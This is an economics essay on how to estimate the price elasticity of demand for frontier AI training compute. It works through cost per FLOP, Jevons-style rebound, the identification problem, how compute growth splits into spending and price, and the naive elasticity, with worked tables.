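# Estimating the Price Elasticity of Demand for Frontier AI Training Compute

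## What a price elasticity of training compute would tell us

The price elasticity of demand for AI training compute measures how much more computation developers would use to train their largest models if computation became cheaper and nothing else changed. Over the past decade, computation has become much cheaper and developers have used vastly more of it. The falling price probably explains part of that growth. But developers had other reasons to train bigger models, including how strikingly models improved with size and how much money investors offered, so we can't tell from the two trends alone how much of the growth came from the falling price.

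### The unit, the run and the price

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text better. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and "compute" means the total number of FLOPs.

A frontier training run produces a model that ranks among the most compute-intensive at its release, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its database to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in training. Training compute for the top five models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

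The relevant price is cost per FLOP, the dollars a developer spends on training divided by the operations it gets for them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives round figures for Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip at the time: about $30,000 to buy, and about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year at full speed. Real training runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting for one another. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) reports a typical rate of about 27% of peak speed. If the owner gets that rate and spreads the purchase price evenly over four years, the chip costs $7,500 a year and performs about 8 × 10²¹ operations in that year, or roughly a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost a little over $90 million in chips, before electricity, cooling, networking or staff.

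Cost per FLOP can fall even as chips get more expensive. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one but performs four times as much computation, the cost per FLOP halves.

### What the elasticity measures

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity buyers want when the price falls by one percent and all else stays the same. If Q is the compute that developers want at price P, then

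$$\varepsilon = -\frac{P}{Q}\cdot\frac{dQ}{dP} = -\frac{d\ln Q}{d\ln P}$$

Buyers want less at higher prices, so dQ/dP is negative, and the minus sign in front makes ε positive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) uses this convention. Other papers keep the negative sign, so an elasticity below −1 in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) is the same as ε above 1 here.

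When price rises, total spending rises if the elasticity ε is below one, which economists call inelastic demand, and falls if ε is above one, which they call elastic demand. At exactly one, the change in quantity cancels the change in price and spending stays the same. Macmillan's textbook page *What the Price Elasticity of Demand Tells Us* gives the example of a bridge toll that rises from $0.90 to $1.10, a 20% increase measured from the midpoint. If daily crossings fall from 1,050 to 950, a 10% drop, the elasticity is 0.5 and drivers' total daily spending rises from $945 to $1,045. If crossings instead fall from 1,200 to 800, a 40% drop, the elasticity is 2 and spending falls from $1,080 to $880.

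Compute has been getting cheaper, so the bridge runs in reverse: a lower price raises total spending if demand is elastic and lowers it if demand is inelastic. If ε is the same at every price, compute is proportional to P^(−ε) and spending to P^(1−ε). Halving the price then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Compute changes by a factor of | Spending changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
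| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 23 | 11 |

The figure in the last row is close to what one gets by attributing all the growth in training compute since 2020 to its falling price.

A forecaster predicting what happens to training runs if chips stop improving needs to know which row is right, as does a government considering a tax on compute. If a tax doubled the price, developers would use about 71% as much compute as before at an elasticity of 0.5, 25% at 2, and about 4% at 4.5. The tax would mostly raise revenue at an elasticity of 0.5, but at 4.5 it would nearly end frontier training at its former scale.

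The table assumes a constant elasticity for convenience, but there is no particular reason to expect real demand to have one. Along a straight-line demand curve, for instance, the elasticity is different at every price, so an estimate from a 10% price change might be badly off for a tenfold one. Elasticity also depends on how long buyers have to respond. A developer can't do much in a month about a drop in the price of compute, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The response over five years could be several times the response over six months, so an elasticity is incomplete without a time horizon.

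### Rebound and backfire

The same arithmetic determines whether more efficient chips save resources. Suppose a new chip does the same training with half the resources. Resource use would halve if developers kept training the same models, but training is now cheaper, so they train more. This extra use is called rebound if it offsets part of the saving and backfire if it exceeds all of it.

More efficient chips reduce the total resources that go into training only if demand is inelastic, as the spending column of the table shows. If demand for compute stayed the same, a chip that needs half the resources per operation would cut resource use by 50%. At an elasticity of 0.5, resource use falls by only about 29%, because rebound cancels roughly two-fifths of the saving. At an elasticity of 1, rebound cancels the whole saving, and at 2, total resource use doubles.

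The idea comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that using coal more economically would raise Britain's consumption of it, because cheaper power and iron would attract so many new buyers. His best example was Scottish iron, where the coal needed per ton fell to less than a third of its former amount and total coal consumption rose tenfold.

The threshold of one applies to a single resource, such as electricity, only when the price per FLOP falls in proportion to the amount of that resource used per FLOP, and often it doesn't. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of training, and a new chip halves the electricity used per operation while all other costs stay the same. The price falls by only 5%. For total electricity use to rise, developers would have to more than double their compute in response, which takes an elasticity above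 13. By contrast, a chip that halves the cost per operation but uses the same electricity per operation raises total electricity use at any elasticity above zero. Whether more efficient chips save energy therefore depends on which kind of efficiency improves.

Backfire is less common than AI commentary suggests. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* agrees that spending on AI compute will probably rise, but warns against basing that prediction on the Jevons paradox, because no economic law makes efficiency increase consumption and most empirical studies of modern energy markets find rebound short of backfire.

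People who model AI's electricity use have to assume a price elasticity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which adds AI computing to an existing model of energy and the economy, sets it between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that electricity and compute are a small share of what AI services are worth. Demand in that range is inelastic. The paper borrows this assumption from work on internet services and applies it to AI services in general. The reasoning carries over poorly to a frontier training run, where compute is one of the developer's main costs.

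### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

A demand curve shows how much buyers want at each price, with everything else fixed. The elasticity describes its slope in percentage terms. Quantity can grow because the price falls, which moves buyers along the curve, or because buyers want more at the same price, which shifts the whole curve.

Macmillan's *Shifts of the Demand Curve* points out that even economists will say "demand for air travel has doubled" because of cheaper fares, when they mean that people moved along the demand curve. A family that flies twice a year instead of once because tickets got cheaper has moved along its demand curve. If it flies twice because a parent got a raise while fares stayed the same, its curve has shifted. Changes in tastes and in the prices of related goods are other common causes of a shift.

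Suppose that over fifteen years air fares halve and the number of trips quadruples. That record is consistent with different elasticities, depending on what else increased demand. If lower fares caused the whole increase, the elasticity is 2. If rising incomes would have doubled the number of trips even at the old fares, lower fares account for only the other doubling, and the elasticity is 1. If incomes would have quadrupled trips at the old fares, lower fares had no effect and the elasticity is zero.

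For training compute, a demand shift is a change in the compute that developers want at an unchanged price. In logarithms, the bookkeeping is:

growth in compute = ε × fall in price + demand shift

Data can supply the growth in compute and the fall in price, but however precise they are, they leave one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the shift in demand. If the price halves while compute grows 23-fold, an elasticity of 4.5 with no demand shift fits the data. So does an elasticity of 0.5 with a demand shift that would have multiplied compute by 16 at the old price.

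Economists ran into this problem about a century ago, when they tried to estimate demand curves from market data. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, explained that whether the fitted line resembles the demand curve or the supply curve depends on which of the two shifted more. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification in Economic Model Construction*, gave the problem its standard form. A single commodity has a straight demand line and a straight supply line, whose slopes are fixed but whose levels shift from period to period for reasons that aren't directly observed. Each period's data point is where the two lines cross. If only the supply line moves, the points trace out the demand line, so its slope can be measured. If both move, a line fitted through the points may have neither slope.

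In the market for training compute, chipmakers have kept improving supply while developers' demand has grown. Demand also affects the price. According to *GATE*, the cost of each extra unit of compute rises steeply once investment is large on a global scale, because the semiconductor supply chain can't expand that fast. A surge in demand can therefore hold up the price whose effect we are trying to measure.

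This is why rising totals are weak evidence of rebound. Morand and colleagues estimated training energy from the hardware and running times of 234 AI models. Energy use rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025 even though chips became exponentially more efficient, and the models that ran on more efficient chips used more energy. They call this consistent with rebound, but it is also consistent with developers wanting bigger models for unrelated reasons and buying the newest chips, which happened to be the efficient ones. Jevons's iron example has the same weakness, because the writer he quotes attributed the growth of the iron trade to cheaper smelting only "in some part".

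A movement along the demand curve can be hard to distinguish from a shift of the curve. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that when AI models become cheaper to run, users adopt more elaborate software agents that consume more compute, so the price drop itself shifts the curve. The paper counts this as part of an "aggregate" elasticity. That seems right for a ten-year forecast, because new uses have time to appear, but wrong for predicting the effect of a price cut over the next few months.

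Searches up to December 2026 found no published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for frontier training compute. Hull and Sattath, writing in November 2026, knew of none even for matrix multiplication, the operation that uses most of the compute in AI training. The closest estimates they could list were for rented cloud servers, and ranged from about 0.5 to 1.2. The nearest work on training, Hao and Merrill's *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), is theoretical. It derives ceilings on how fast a profit-maximising developer's training budget should grow as hardware improves. Those ceilings follow from assumptions about customers and about how models improve with size, not from data on how developers responded when the price of compute changed.

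## Splitting the growth of training compute into spending and price

Developers rarely publish what they pay per operation, so analysts infer it from estimates of what a training run cost and how many operations it took. Errors in either estimate carry over into the price, and the fall in price that analysts measure depends heavily on which estimates they use.

### The growth identity

A developer that spends S dollars at a cost of P dollars per FLOP gets C = S/P operations. In logarithms, the change from one year to the next is

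$$\Delta\ln C = \Delta\ln S - \Delta\ln P$$

Because the price has been falling, the growth rate of compute equals the growth rate of spending plus the rate at which the price falls. These rates are in logarithms, which turn the product of yearly growth factors into a sum, so spending and price each have a definite share of the total. The identity holds whatever made developers spend more, and the falling price may be one of the reasons.

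Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, each dollar buys 5/3.5, or about 1.43, times as many operations as the year before, so the cost per FLOP falls by about 30% a year. In natural logarithms, the growth in compute (1.61) is the sum of the growth in spending (1.25) and the growth in operations per dollar (0.36), so spending accounts for about 78% of the growth and the falling price for about 22%.

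The 22% is much less certain than the growth in compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for the compute trend, but the cost trend comes without an interval or a description of the sample. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year and compute grew 4-fold, the price fell by a factor of only 1.14 a year and spending accounts for 90% of the growth in compute. If compute grew 6-fold, the price fell by a factor of 1.71 and spending accounts for 70%. Because compute and cost grew at similar rates, a modest error in either makes a large error in the estimated price decline. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because analysts often estimate both compute and cost from the same count of chips and hours, and errors in that count partly cancel when they divide one by the other.

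### Why the older figures give a different split

Falling prices account for much more of the growth in an older pair of estimates. Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year among models released since 2018. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Together these figures imply that cost per FLOP fell by a factor of 1.75 a year. Spending then accounts for about 61% of the growth and price for 39%.

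The price may have fallen faster in the earlier years, but the two pairs are weak evidence of this because they differ in many other ways. The cost and compute figures in the older pair cover different periods. The cost figure comes from 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and the compute figure starts in 2018. The 2026 compute trend starts in 2020.

The samples also contain different kinds of model. Both older figures use the ten most compute-intensive models of any kind at the time of release, while the 2026 compute trend uses the top five language models. The cost per operation varied widely among early systems. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of October 2017, at $600,000 for 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is over $900 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. An image-recognition model that Google and Carnegie Mellon researchers published three months earlier cost about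 $24 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A sample that starts with expensive game-playing systems and ends with language models therefore shows a steep fall in price that no buyer experienced, because the mix of models changed.

The split also depends on how Google's chips are priced. Google trains its models on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it long used itself and rented out but did not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had no sale price and estimated what the chips cost to make. When they left out models trained on TPUs, cost growth rose from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year. Combined with 4.2-fold annual growth in compute, that gives a price falling by a factor of 1.4 a year and a spending share of 77%. This is almost exactly the 2026 split, so the treatment of Google's chips is enough to close the gap. The comparison is rough, because the same models should also be dropped from the compute trend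 and only 22 models remain in the cost trend.

A crude check is to compare two models trained on Nvidia chips. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-3 (May 2020) used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $2 million, and Grok 4 (July 2025) used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $500 million. Between the two, compute grew 4.2-fold a year and cost grew 2.9-fold a year, so cost per FLOP fell by a factor of 1.44 a year. The listed costs have only one significant digit, so rounding alone could put that factor anywhere from 1.34 to 1.53.

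| Figures | Compute, growth per year | Spending, growth per year | Yearly fall in cost per FLOP (factor) | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 78% |
| Older pair | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.75 | 61% |
| Older pair, costs without TPUs | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.40 | 77% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 only | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 75% |

The lower figure for the price looks better supported, at least for developers who buy Nvidia's chips. The choice of figure affects the elasticity because the fall in price is its denominator.

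Newer data alone don't resolve the disagreement about spending. Epoch AI still reports 2.4-fold growth from its list, which runs to mid-2025, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes development budgets as growing 2-fold to 3-fold a year. The 3.5-fold figure is the highest and least documented of these.

### What the extra spending bought

A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Epoch AI measured how fast the first three factors grew in a sample of 63 models released since 2018, each in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The sample excluded fine-tuned versions of earlier models.

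The analysts fitted an exponential trend to each quantity and used a bootstrap to see how much the trends depended on which models were in the sample. They drew 500 new samples at random from the original, allowing repeats within each, and refitted the trend to each one. The last column shows the range of the middle 80% of the results.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
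| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 |

More chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer training for about a third, and faster chips for the rest. The three trends multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models are missing different data. Among models with data on all three quantities, the product grew 4.27-fold.

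The results hold up fairly well when the sample changes. Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences when it used the top five or top fifteen models instead of the top ten, although the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth in compute among the top five. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from about 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which is a large change for one extra year of data.

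Multiplying the number of chips by training time gives chip-hours, which grew about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew at a similar rate, 2.4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, so the price of a chip-hour stayed about the same while each new generation of chips did more computation per hour. The 2026 figures also fit this pattern. If chip speed kept growing 1.41-fold a year, 5-fold growth in compute required chip-hours to grow about 3.5-fold, which matches the growth in cost. The difference between the old and new cost figures therefore comes mainly from the number of chip-hours developers used, rather than the price of each hour.

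Faster chips alone don't account for the older pair's price decline of 1.75-fold a year. Better use of the chips might explain some of the difference. Among the 22 models with data, the fraction of peak speed that runs achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year, though the 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2 includes no improvement. Combining this with faster chips and a slightly cheaper chip-hour gives a price decline of about 1.67-fold a year. The older figure is therefore possible, but only if every uncertain quantity falls on the side that makes the price decline faster.

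"Spending" can mean the cost of a training run or the money spent buying chips, and longer training raises only the first. A developer that runs the same chips for twice as long uses twice the chip-hours, which doubles the cost of the run without any new chips being bought. Epoch AI found that training time for the top five language models since 2020 grew 1.4-fold a year. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. It estimated that the trend would reach this limit around 2027. After that, 5-fold growth would have to come from more chips and faster ones.

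### Which price a developer pays

Any version of cost per FLOP starts from what a chip costs for an hour and divides by the operations it performs in that hour:

$$P = \frac{\text{cost of a chip-hour}}{3600 \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves. The candidate prices differ mostly in the value used for a chip-hour.

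The simplest option is to track the purchase price of chips. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the dollars buyers spent on them, covering 24 chip models from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Widely sold chips count for more, so the measure reflects the average price buyers paid. The average rose in spurts as new chips came out, so the yearly rate depends a good deal on the start and end dates. The gains came from speed. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast.

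A longer record gives a similar rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Speed therefore rose 1.62-fold a year and price 1.15-fold, so operations per dollar grew about 1.42-fold a year. An older Epoch AI estimate was 1.35-fold.

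These figures all describe the chip, which accounts for less than half the cost of training. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44% of hardware and energy costs on average, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. If the chip's cost per operation falls by a factor of 1.49 a year and everything else by a factor of 1.2, the total cost per operation falls by a factor of only 1.31. The 49% figure therefore probably overstates how fast training became cheaper, unless the other components improved just as quickly.

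Amortized cost includes these other components and charges each run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at the pace at which new chips improve, which they took to be 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38-fold. A chip is then worth about 72% of its starting value after a year. Their formula is

$$\text{amortized cost} \approx \text{value of hardware per chip} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

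where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.14 ln 10, about 0.32, is the yearly rate of loss.

Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by another 1.23 for networking, which brings the installed cost of the $30,000 H100 from the earlier example to about $60,500. Multiplying that by 0.32 and dividing by 8,760 gives $2.23 an hour for a new chip. A year later the same chip costs $1.61 an hour. The earlier example counted only the chip's purchase price and came to $0.86 an hour.

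The drop from $2.23 to $1.61 follows from the assumption about how quickly chips lose value, not from observed market prices. A price series built this way therefore partly reflects an assumption that prices fall. Cottier and colleagues varied the assumption within reasonable limits and found similar growth in costs. That supports the long-run trend, but the numbers are unsuitable for studying how developers react to a price change in a particular year.

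Cloud rental prices avoid the problem because they are actual market prices for an hour of chip time. Using them, Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.5-fold a year, statistically indistinguishable from 2.4-fold, though the cost of each run was about twice as high on average. Public rental prices include the cloud company's margin, and large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. If list prices were always double the true price, the growth rate would not change, but if discounts deepened as developers got larger, list prices would understate the fall in price. Rental prices also respond to shortages, as they did in 2026.

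The two methods sometimes also agree on the level of cost. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run cost about $490 million, and a calculation from depreciation and electricity gave the same figure.

Economists would usually prefer the user cost, which is everything an owner gives up by keeping a chip for a period. For a year it is

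$$u = K(i + d) + e + m$$

where K is the value of the installed chip, i the interest rate, d the rate at which the chip loses value, e the electricity bill and m upkeep. Cottier and colleagues counted loss of value and electricity, but left out interest, maintenance, staff at the data centre and the building itself. Those omissions are large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre.

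For the H100 above, an interest rate of 10% adds $0.69 an hour. Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4 imply about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so electricity at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $0.15 an hour. The total is $3.07 an hour before upkeep and the building, or $2.73 at an interest rate of 5%. A rise in interest rates from 5% to 10% would raise the price of compute by about 13%, cancelling roughly a third of a typical year's decline. None of the other candidates, except perhaps rental prices, would reflect this increase.

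Faster chip improvement also raises the user cost of owning chips now, even as it makes future compute cheaper. If chips lose value at the rate implied by 49% yearly progress instead of 38%, their owner pays nearly a quarter more in depreciation for each hour of the first year. A developer deciding whether to train now or wait faces both effects.

### What counts as the same operation

FLOPs vary somewhat in quality because chips can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers. Using fewer bits reduces precision but allows more operations per second. Developers have moved to shorter formats as they have learned to train with them. Switching from 16 to 8 bits typically yields about twice as many operations from the same chip, which roughly halves the cost per FLOP even though the chip's price hasn't changed.

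How fast the price falls therefore depends on the format. The same record of Nvidia's chips implies that operations per dollar grew 1.42-fold a year at 16 bits and 1.32-fold at 32 bits. At 64 bits, which scientific computing uses more than AI does, growth was between 1.05-fold and 1.22-fold. Epoch AI's 49% figure is based on operations multiplied by their number of bits, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations at twice the speed does not change it. Its breakdown of training compute instead uses each chip's speed in the format the developer used, where that format is known, so part of the 1.41-fold growth in chip speed comes from using shorter numbers. Dividing a compute series measured one way by a price series measured the other way mixes two units.

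Utilization affects the price just as directly. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed. At $2.23 an hour, an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2.06 per 10¹⁸ FLOP at 30% utilization and $1.24 at 50%. Raising utilization lowers the price of compute just as a better chip would, and a price series built from chip specifications leaves this out. But developers partly choose their own utilization. One planning a very large run has more reason to pay engineers to improve it, and in that case demand affects the measured price.

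Calculating utilization can also help identify inconsistent estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, which implies about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. That is 56% of the H100's 16-bit peak, above the typical range. The run may have been unusually efficient or used some 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

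Networking matters less. Cottier and colleagues assumed that links between servers make up 19% of the cost of every cluster, and a constant share doesn't affect growth. If the true share had risen from 10% to 20% as clusters got bigger over eight years, the full price would have fallen about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than they estimated.

In-house chips are a bigger difficulty. For Google's TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an equivalent chip on the open market. They used a figure in between, about $5,200. On that basis, Google's PaLM 2 (May 2023) cost about $0.68 per 10¹⁸ FLOP in Epoch AI's list, compared with $1.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023). Much of this difference is probably Nvidia's profit margin. The 49% figure for chips is affected in the same way, because it values Google's and Amazon's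 chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers.

Manufacturing cost is the right measure of the resources training uses up, but it is a poor guide to demand. Google could rent its TPUs to customers instead of training on them, and the rent it gives up is a cost regardless of what the chips cost to make. An average that mixes the two kinds of chip can also fall just because Google trained more of the largest models that year.

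Chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% a year in current dollars. Spending and price must both be in constant dollars or both in current dollars. Otherwise, the split will be off by about 3% a year because of inflation.

### Which compute a developer demands

Almost every figure so far refers to the final training run, which produced the released model. Data on final runs go back furthest, and developers used to publish enough about them for outsiders to estimate their compute. But before a final run, a developer trains many smaller models to test ideas, and some large runs fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone (90% interval).

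If that multiple stayed the same, research compute and final runs grew at the same rate, so it wouldn't matter which was measured. If the multiple rose from 1.2 to 4 over five years, research compute grew 27% a year faster than final runs, and the elasticity could differ between the two. Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer spends the saving on twice as many experiments while keeping its final run the same size. Its demand for final-run compute would look completely unresponsive to price, although the developer responded strongly.

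The cost of final training runs greatly understates spending on research compute. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running its models, and another $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years. The $3 billion is six times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, a mid-2025 model whose training run is still the largest in Epoch AI's records.

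It has also become harder to define what counts as the final run. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and learns from the results. A data series that counts only pretraining misses any growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a series starts including reinforcement learning partway through, the change in definition appears as a jump in demand.

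The widest measure is everything a lab spends on compute. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending grew 3-fold a year. If each dollar bought 1.43 times as many operations every year, 4-fold growth in spending means Anthropic's total compute grew about 5.7-fold a year, while OpenAI's grew about 4.3-fold. The trend for training runs, 5-fold a year, falls between the two.

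Total spending comes from company finances, so it doesn't depend on guesses about individual models. But it includes the compute that serves paying customers, which grows when more people use chatbots, even if training compute doesn't. For labs inside larger companies, the total is also a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

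Research compute is probably the best measure of what developers demand when they decide how much to train, but nobody outside the labs has a long record of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute. For now, outside researchers have to choose between a long series on final training runs, which relies increasingly on inferred values, and a short series on total spending, which doesn't separate training from everything else.

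### If public compute estimates are too high

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many of the models used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

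The statement covers "most" models, so the largest could have used more. It still contradicts some careful guesses. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If those models are among the ones Kaplan meant, as Nesov thinks likely, that guess was at least three times too high. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, so the revised guess cuts the number of operations to about a quarter but the amount of hardware only to half. An error in a compute estimate therefore needn't produce an equally large error in the cost estimate.

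If outsiders had always estimated training compute at three times its true value, they would still measure its growth rate correctly. Their growth rate would be wrong if the error had grown over time, and there is reason to think it has. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training data in 2020, but the leading labs now keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so estimates for recent models depend more on guesswork.

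If estimates were accurate in 2020 and the overestimate then grew steadily to a factor of k by 2026, measured annual growth would be k^(1/6) times true annual growth. With k = 3, measured growth of 5-fold a year would correspond to true growth of 5/1.20, or about 4.2-fold.

The effect on the split depends on where the spending figures came from. If analysts worked out a run's cost from their estimate of its compute, the cost is too high by the same factor. The error then cancels when cost is divided by compute, and the price still falls by a factor of 1.43 a year. If they took spending from company accounts, spending growth stays at 3.5-fold a year, and the correction changes only the price estimate.

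| Overestimate by 2026 | True growth in compute per year | Spending share, if costs share the error | Spending share, if costs are right | Yearly fall in price, if costs are right (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 78% | 78% | 1.43 |
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 1.27 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 75% | 88% | 1.19 |
| 4-fold | 4.0 | 74% | 91% | 1.13 |

Most published costs of individual runs are calculated from chip-hours or compute, so the third column is probably more accurate for those series. The last two columns matter for anyone who divides a lab's reported budget by outsiders' estimates of its compute.

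The table pessimistically assumes that the same error affects every model in the trend. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. If outsiders overestimated two of the top five models threefold by 2026 and got the rest right, true growth would be about 4.6-fold a year. Correcting the estimates might also push Claude models out of the top five, and the trend would then depend on whichever models replaced them.

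## What elasticity the growth figures imply

The simplest way to turn the growth figures into an elasticity is to divide the growth in compute by the fall in its price, both in logarithms. The result is the naive elasticity. It's naive because it assumes that developers would have used the same amount of compute every year if the price had stayed the same. Epoch AI's 2026 figures, 5-fold yearly growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in spending, give

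$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5-\ln 3.5}=\frac{1.61}{0.36}\approx 4.5$$

The older pair of growth figures, 4.2-fold for compute (Epoch AI) and 2.4-fold for costs (Cottier and colleagues), gives an elasticity of about 2.6.

Both figures are high because of how the calculation treats spending. Growth in compute (g) is the sum of growth in spending (s) and the fall in price (d), so the naive elasticity is

$$\frac{g}{d}=\frac{s+d}{d}=1+\frac{s}{d}$$

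The naive elasticity is above 1 whenever spending rises and the price falls, whatever made spending rise, so a value above 1 is not evidence that demand is elastic. Suppose developers spend all the money their investors give them, and that amount grows 3.5-fold a year regardless of what chips cost. Halving the price doubles what a given budget buys, so the true elasticity is exactly 1. The naive elasticity is still 4.5, because the calculation attributes the whole rise in spending to the falling price.

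The naive elasticity is also very sensitive to measurement error. With spending growth held at 3.5-fold, it is 10.4 at the lower limit of Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth and 3.3 at the upper limit. Cottier and colleagues' interval for cost growth, combined with the older compute figure, gives 1.9 to 3.9. Better data would narrow these ranges, but the naive elasticity would still not measure the price elasticity of demand.

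### How much demand would have grown anyway

To get the true elasticity, we need to know how fast demand would have grown at a constant price. Call that yearly rate a, in logarithms. The falling price adds εd to the growth of compute, so

$$g=a+\varepsilon d \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{g-a}{d}$$

The naive elasticity is the special case where a is zero. If demand at a constant price grew as fast as spending, then g − a equals d and the elasticity is 1. If it grew as fast as compute, then the falling price contributed nothing to that growth and the elasticity is 0.

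With the 2026 figures, each elasticity requires a particular growth rate of demand at a constant price:

| Elasticity | Yearly growth in demand at a constant price | Yearly growth in compute due to the falling price | Share of compute growth due to the falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 11% |
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 22% |
| 2 | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 44% |
| 4.5 | none | 5-fold | 100% |

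In every row, the two growth factors multiply to about 5. Spending is compute times price, so it also grows 3.5-fold in every row. The observed growth rates therefore fit all four elasticities equally well.

If the growth rates stay the same, each new year of data gives the same equation again. More years make the estimates of g and d more precise but don't otherwise help estimate the elasticity.

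Demand is elastic if developers' demand at a constant price would have grown less than 3.5-fold a year, and inelastic if it would have grown more. The elasticity is 1.4 at 3-fold growth and 0.6 at 4-fold growth. It is therefore hard to judge whether demand is elastic without knowing quite accurately how fast it would have grown if chips had never become cheaper.

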